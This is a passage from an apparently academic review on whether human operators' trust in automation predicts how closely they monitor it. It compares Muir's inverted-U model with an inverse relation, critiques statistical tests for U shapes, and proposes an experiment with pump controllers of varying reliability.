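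These arguments better support the claim that trust and monitoring are related than the claim that trust is useful for predicting monitoring. A correlation of −0.31 means that trust accounts for about 10 percent of the variance between people in how much they look. If operators check the gauge 10 times an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 4, those whose trust is one standard deviation above average would check about 8.8 times an hour on average, but about a third of them would check fewer than 5 times or more than 12.

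## Where the views part: distrust, manual control and the range of trust tested

Muir's model and the inverse view make the same prediction for people whose trust lies between moderate and complete. To test which is right, researchers need participants who firmly distrust the automation and are free to stop using it, but few experiments have included such people.

### Who could switch the automation off

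The decision model above gives Muir's curve only if the operator can switch to manual control. Without that option, the two views make the same prediction.

Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, studied people who could not take the wheel, because the researchers wanted all participants to go through the same events. They asked 90 people by email about their trust in automated driving, sorted them into a trustful and a distrustful cluster, and invited the 20 most extreme people from each. The participants spent 30 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 130 kilometres an hour. They could read, text or play games on a tablet. The car braked hard twice, once for roadworks and once behind a slow truck.

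The distrustful group watched the road 43.4 percent of the time and the trustful group 28.3 percent. Fourteen of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with six of the 20 trustful drivers, but this imbalance probably did not cause the gap, because in the regression women looked at the road less than men with the same level of trust.

This is good evidence that distrustful people watch more when they cannot take over. The decision model does not explain it, because a driver who cannot take the wheel or correct a mistake gains nothing from watching, however little they trust the car. Nervousness is a likelier reason, unless the participants thought they could still step in.

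The table lists what a distrustful person could do instead of supervising in this study and in others.

| Who supervised what | Alternative to supervising | Do the two views disagree about low trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering students, pasteurizer pump | Run the pump by hand | Yes |
| Drivers, automated car in heavy rain | Drive by hand | Yes |
| Railway signallers, automatic route setting | Set routes by hand or turn the automation off | Yes |
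| Pedestrians, driverless cars | Wait for an empty road | Partly |
| Students, weapons detector that scanned every bag | None, but they could overrule it | No |
| Drivers with high or low initial trust, simulated motorway | None | No |

The pasteurizer experiments are the best evidence against Muir's curve, because operators could take manual control and Muir and Moray still found that monitoring rose as trust fell. But the experiments had very few participants, who hardly used the automatic pump. The drivers in the rain also watched more as their trust fell, but their average trust fell only to the middle of the scale. The signallers' monitoring was unrelated to their trust. On the weak-link view, the option of manual control should make little difference to the effect of trust, because workload and display position should outweigh trust in every case.

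Experimenters may also have prevented the behaviour that Muir predicted. Drzakowski had the weapons detector scan every bag because students who had a choice hardly used it, and Manchon and colleagues ruled out manual driving for a similar reason. Both decisions make sense when every participant must provide data, but they exclude the people at the low end of Muir's curve, who would have given up on the automation and stopped looking at it.

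### How much of the trust scale the experiments covered

If monitoring follows Muir's curve exactly, with m = 4t(1 − t), where t is trust from 0 to 1, it is 0 at both ends of the scale and 1 in the middle. The correlation between trust and monitoring then depends on which part of the scale the participants' trust covers. The table assumes their trust is spread evenly over that part.

| Range of trust in the sample | Participants below the peak | Correlation |
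|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0% | −0.97 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 33% | −0.79 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 44% | −0.40 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 0.97 |

A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that the inverse view is right, and one who saw only the fourth would conclude that trust is unrelated to monitoring, although the same curve produced both rows. In the second row, the correlation is still strongly negative even though a third of the participants are already past the peak.

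Real data are noisier. If trust accounted for only half of the variance in monitoring, each correlation would be multiplied by 0.71, and the third row would give −0.28, close to Patton's average of −0.31. However, a weak, steady decline would also give an average of −0.31 and, in small samples, the same mixture of negative and null results. The two explanations differ among people with low trust, where Muir's curve produces a positive correlation between trust and monitoring, while a steady decline produces one only by chance.

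Few participants have been at the low end of the trust scale. With ratings rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest, the drivers studied by Ebinger and colleagues had an average trust of 0.79 in the calm drive and 0.46 in the risky one, and the pedestrians who met driverless cars averaged 0.78. In the study by Manchon and colleagues, the trustful drivers began at 0.74 and the distrustful ones at 0.38. The distrustful drivers had been picked out of 90 people for their distrust, yet their average rose to 0.57 by the end of the half-hour drive. Their initial average on the original six-point question was 2.90, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so very few of them can have chosen the lowest answer. In the supervisory task by Foroughi and colleagues, the least reliable display was right 70 percent of the time, so nobody who judged it correctly would have firmly distrusted it.

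Firm distrust is also hard to produce in a short session. Twenty of the drivers studied by Ebinger and colleagues met failures early in a drive, and their trust dropped after the first one. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, their trust was significantly higher, and it kept rising for some time. A few failures in an otherwise reliable drive seem to lower trust only briefly, without convincing the driver that the machine will fail.

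### Testing for a U shape

Researchers usually test for a U shape by fitting the regression monitoring = a + b × trust + c × trust² and reporting a U if c differs significantly from zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, used simulations to show that this procedure often finds U shapes where there are none. In some realistic conditions it always classifies a logarithm, which never stops rising, as U-shaped. In other conditions it misses a real U even with unlimited data.

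The procedure fails because a quadratic curve cannot level off without turning back. If the true relation is steep in one place and nearly flat in another, the fitted curve follows the steep part and then bends back over the flat part. Suppose that operators with trust ratings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 check the pump 10.6, 10.4, 10.2, 10 and 2 times an hour. Monitoring falls with each increase in trust, so the inverse view is right. With equal numbers of operators at each rating, the best-fitting quadratic curve rises from 9.9 checks at a trust rating of 0 to 11.6 at about 30, then falls to 2.9 at 100. In a large enough sample, the squared term would be significant and the curve would look like Muir's.

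Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found a published example of the same error. A survey of 188 employees and their supervisors had concluded that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. About 38 percent of the employees were near the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10 percent were near the top. The steep rise among light users bent the fitted curve downwards among heavy users, and when Simonsohn left out the light users, the downturn disappeared. In trust experiments, most participants are usually at the trusting end, so a steep fall in monitoring there could make the fitted curve show a false decline at the distrustful end, where there are hardly any data.

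Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one straight line to the low values of trust and another to the high values. The data show a U only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. For Muir's curve, the first line has to rise and the second has to fall. In the pump example both lines fall wherever one divides the data, so the test would not find a U.

The difficult part is deciding where to divide the data. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the dividing point to give the weaker line more statistical power and the stronger line less. The lines do not have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side.

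A reader, Yair Heller, soon found that the test reported a false U about 20 percent of the time when the data were much noisier on one side than the other. Simonsohn corrected this by calculating standard errors that do not assume equal noise. Researchers who study monitoring will need the correction, because operators who look about twice an hour can differ from each other much less than those who look about 12 times an hour.

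Gelman, who had passed on Heller's message, was not persuaded by the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that Heller and Simonsohn both used (*Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)*, 2017). Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, had already argued that the usual test for a U shape is flawed and derived a stricter one. Simonsohn objects that their test is valid only if the true relation is quadratic, and there is no particular reason to think that the relation between trust and monitoring is.

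The two-lines test needs many participants. If the correlation between trust and looking were 0.31 below the peak and −0.31 above it, a study with 20 participants on each side would find both lines significant only about 7 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 105 participants on each side, and the distrustful half would be much harder to recruit.

### What a low rating means

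Even with enough low ratings, a researcher would need to know whether they indicate firm distrust or only doubt. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, tested the common assumption that distrust is the opposite of trust. They gave 120 students a list of 96 words, such as "reliability" and "deception". Each student rated how closely the words were related to trust or to distrust, with respect to machines, other people or trust in general. For machines, the average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 across the words. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one scale and do not need separate questionnaires.

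But the students rated words, not a machine they had used. The correlation shows that a word closely related to trust is unrelated or opposed to distrust, which does not mean that a person with little trust in a machine strongly distrusts it. The words "hot" and "cold" would probably give a similar correlation, though water can be neither.

The questionnaire that came out of this work can help, depending on how researchers score it. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express suspicion, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. The other seven are favourable, including one about familiarity with the system. A researcher might reverse the scores on the five suspicious items and average all twelve.

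A newcomer who sees no grounds for confidence or suspicion might answer 1 to every item and would score 3.5. A veteran who has watched the controller fail every second day might answer 4 to every item and would score 4. These averages are close, but scoring suspicion and confidence separately would give the newcomer 1 on both and the veteran 4 on both. An operator who knows the controller well and is certain that it will flood the tank might give 7 to the suspicious items and to familiarity and 1 to the rest, for an average of 1.5. This assumes that the operator is willing to call a machine deceptive and underhanded. If the operator answers 1 to those two items instead, the average rises to 2.5.

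Some research treats trust as low when it is lower than the machine warrants. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, associated this "under-trust" with more scanning of the screen, which seems to support the inverse view. Their ten participants watched a map of moving targets and accepted or rejected alerts from an automated agent that was right about 50, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They knew the agent's reliability in each session and rated their trust after every six tasks.

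Wang and colleagues measured trust and reliability on the same scale from 0 to 100 and counted a person as under-trusting when trust was below 95 percent of reliability. A participant who rated trust in the 90 percent agent at 80 was therefore under-trusting, and one who rated trust in the 50 percent agent at 60 was over-trusting. Because under-trusting people can trust their agent more than over-trusting people do, the result does not show what happens at low trust. The worst agent was right half the time, the rate at which the outcome of the next alert is least predictable, and no agent was wrong nearly all the time.

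Their model recognised 88 percent of the under-trust episodes and 51 percent of the over-trust ones from eye movements alone. It therefore missed about half of the cases in which a supervisor trusted the automation too much, which worry safety engineers most.

### Watching the automation or doing its work

Which view the data support can depend on whether looks at the gauge during manual control count as monitoring. Suppose a trusting operator leaves the controller on for an hour and looks at the gauge twice. A distrustful colleague runs the pump by hand for 54 minutes, looking at the gauge 20 times, and tries the controller for 6 minutes, looking once.

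| What counts as monitoring | Trusting operator | Distrustful operator |
|---|---|---|
| All looks at the gauge in the hour | 2 | 21 |
| Looks per hour of automatic running | 2 | 10 |
| Looks at the controller's work in the hour | 2 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same hour, but the first two favour the inverse view and the last favours Muir. The last row is closest to Muir's claim that people who distrust a machine rarely check it. The second row instead measures how closely people watch a machine they distrust during the short times when they use it. The same operators might rarely use the machine but watch it closely when they do, in which case Muir's prediction and the inverse relationship in the pasteurizer experiments would not conflict.

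*Understanding Is Key*, by Nora Balfe and colleagues, is the best available study of experienced people who can choose manual control. The researchers watched 21 railway signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of the system, for 90 minutes at a time and noted every five seconds what they were doing. The automation sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can turn it off, disable it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. They rarely turn it off completely, but one of the 21 chose to work without it.

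Signallers spent an average of 48 percent of their time monitoring, but the figure ranged from 16 to 73 percent. It varied widely even among signallers on the same workstation, at the same time of day and with nearly identical traffic. Balfe and colleagues expected signallers with lower trust to monitor more, but they found no difference in trust between those who monitored most and those who monitored least. Signallers who intervened often, however, trusted the automation less and found it harder to predict than those who rarely intervened.

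This fits the first half of Muir's reasoning, that people who distrust a machine take over its work, and it does not support the inverse view. But the comparison of monitoring involved only 8 signallers in the low group and 6 in the high group, so it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one and a half standard deviations. The results on intervention are more reliable. The researchers compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities and found nine significant differences, when about three would be expected by chance. Seven of the nine concerned intervention, and all seven showed more trust or better understanding among those who intervened less.

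The signallers' ratings of overall trust averaged around neutral, with three strong disagreements. A neutral rating could be the average of two firm expectations, because all the signallers agreed that the automation performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. A signaller who holds both expectations has little to be uncertain about when traffic is running smoothly, as it was during most of the observations. The group may therefore not have been near the peak of Muir's curve, although the neutral average might suggest it was.

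Their coding also shows how hard it is to separate monitoring from manual work. Balfe and colleagues distinguished passive monitoring, in which the signaller sat back, from active monitoring, in which he sat up. Active monitoring was more common between interventions, and in the pilot study signallers often kept a hand on the trackball as they waited for the right moment to step in. A signaller who does this is already doing part of the automation's job, and is watching partly in order to do it.

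The same problem affects driving studies. In a study by Manchon and colleagues, participants spent about 36 percent of their looking time on the driving environment, averaged over both groups. The figure was 21.9 percent when the researchers counted only the time in which participants did nothing but monitor it, presumably because some looked at the road while listening to the radio or holding a phone. Distrustful drivers looked at the road for longer in total, but not significantly more often.

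### A decisive experiment

An experiment that could settle the dispute would need people who are certain that a machine will fail, and the simplest way to produce that certainty is to have them use a machine that almost always fails. Participants could run a simulated pump with a controller that gets 2, 50 or 98 percent of batches right. During training, the controller would handle every batch and participants would see every result, so they would all learn how often it succeeded. Someone who began with no opinion and then saw two successes in 100 batches would expect the next batch to succeed with a probability of about 3 percent.

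After the training, half of the participants would be able to switch the controller off and work by hand. The other half would have to leave it on but could correct a failed batch after seeing it. With the costs in the worked example above, the views predict the following amounts of monitoring.

| | 2% reliable | 50% reliable | 98% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir's view, with an off switch | Low | High | Low |
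| Decision model, without an off switch | Highest | High | Low |
| Inverse view, in both groups | Highest | High | Low |
| Weak-link view, in both groups | Similar | Similar | Similar |

Muir's view and the inverse view predict different results only for the worst controller, and only when participants have an off switch. If monitoring falls there, the group without an off switch helps show why. If both groups stop looking at the worst controller, it is because they have nothing to learn from it. If only the group with an off switch stops looking, it is because they have given up on the controller.

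To separate monitoring from manual work, the computer should hide two displays behind separate keys, one for the flow of milk and one for what the controller is doing, and each look should take a little time. The controller should keep calculating in the background when a participant works by hand, so that there is still something to check. During manual work, looks at the flow would then count as work, and looks at the controller would count as monitoring.

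Before each set of batches, participants should estimate how many of the next 20 the controller will get right and how sure they are of the estimate. Their confidence separates a firm expectation of failure from a guess. To find out which kind of uncertainty matters, some participants could have 5 training batches and others 100. If people check the 50 percent controller as often after 100 batches as after 5, not knowing the outcome of the next batch is enough to keep them checking. If they check it much less after 100, they look mainly to find out how good the controller is.

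Assigning a separate group of participants to each of the three controllers would be safer than having everyone supervise all three, although it would require more people and give up comparisons within one person, which are unaffected by temperament. In the pasteurizer experiments, distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, and participants in the 2019 study by Foroughi and colleagues looked about equally at displays of very different reliability. Because the experimenters would set the reliability themselves, they could name two comparisons in advance, between the worst controller and the middle one and between the middle one and the best, instead of searching for a peak afterwards. For Muir's model to hold, monitoring would have to be higher for the middle controller in both.

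Giving half of each group a heavier second task would test the weak-link view. If the extra work affected monitoring far more than whether the controller nearly always failed or nearly always worked, trust would be a minor influence, even if its effect had the shape Muir described.

Finally, the experimenters could repair the worst controller halfway through without telling the operators. On Muir's view, operators who had switched it off would keep running the pump by hand, often to the end of the session. On the inverse view, they should still be checking the controller and would soon notice that it works.
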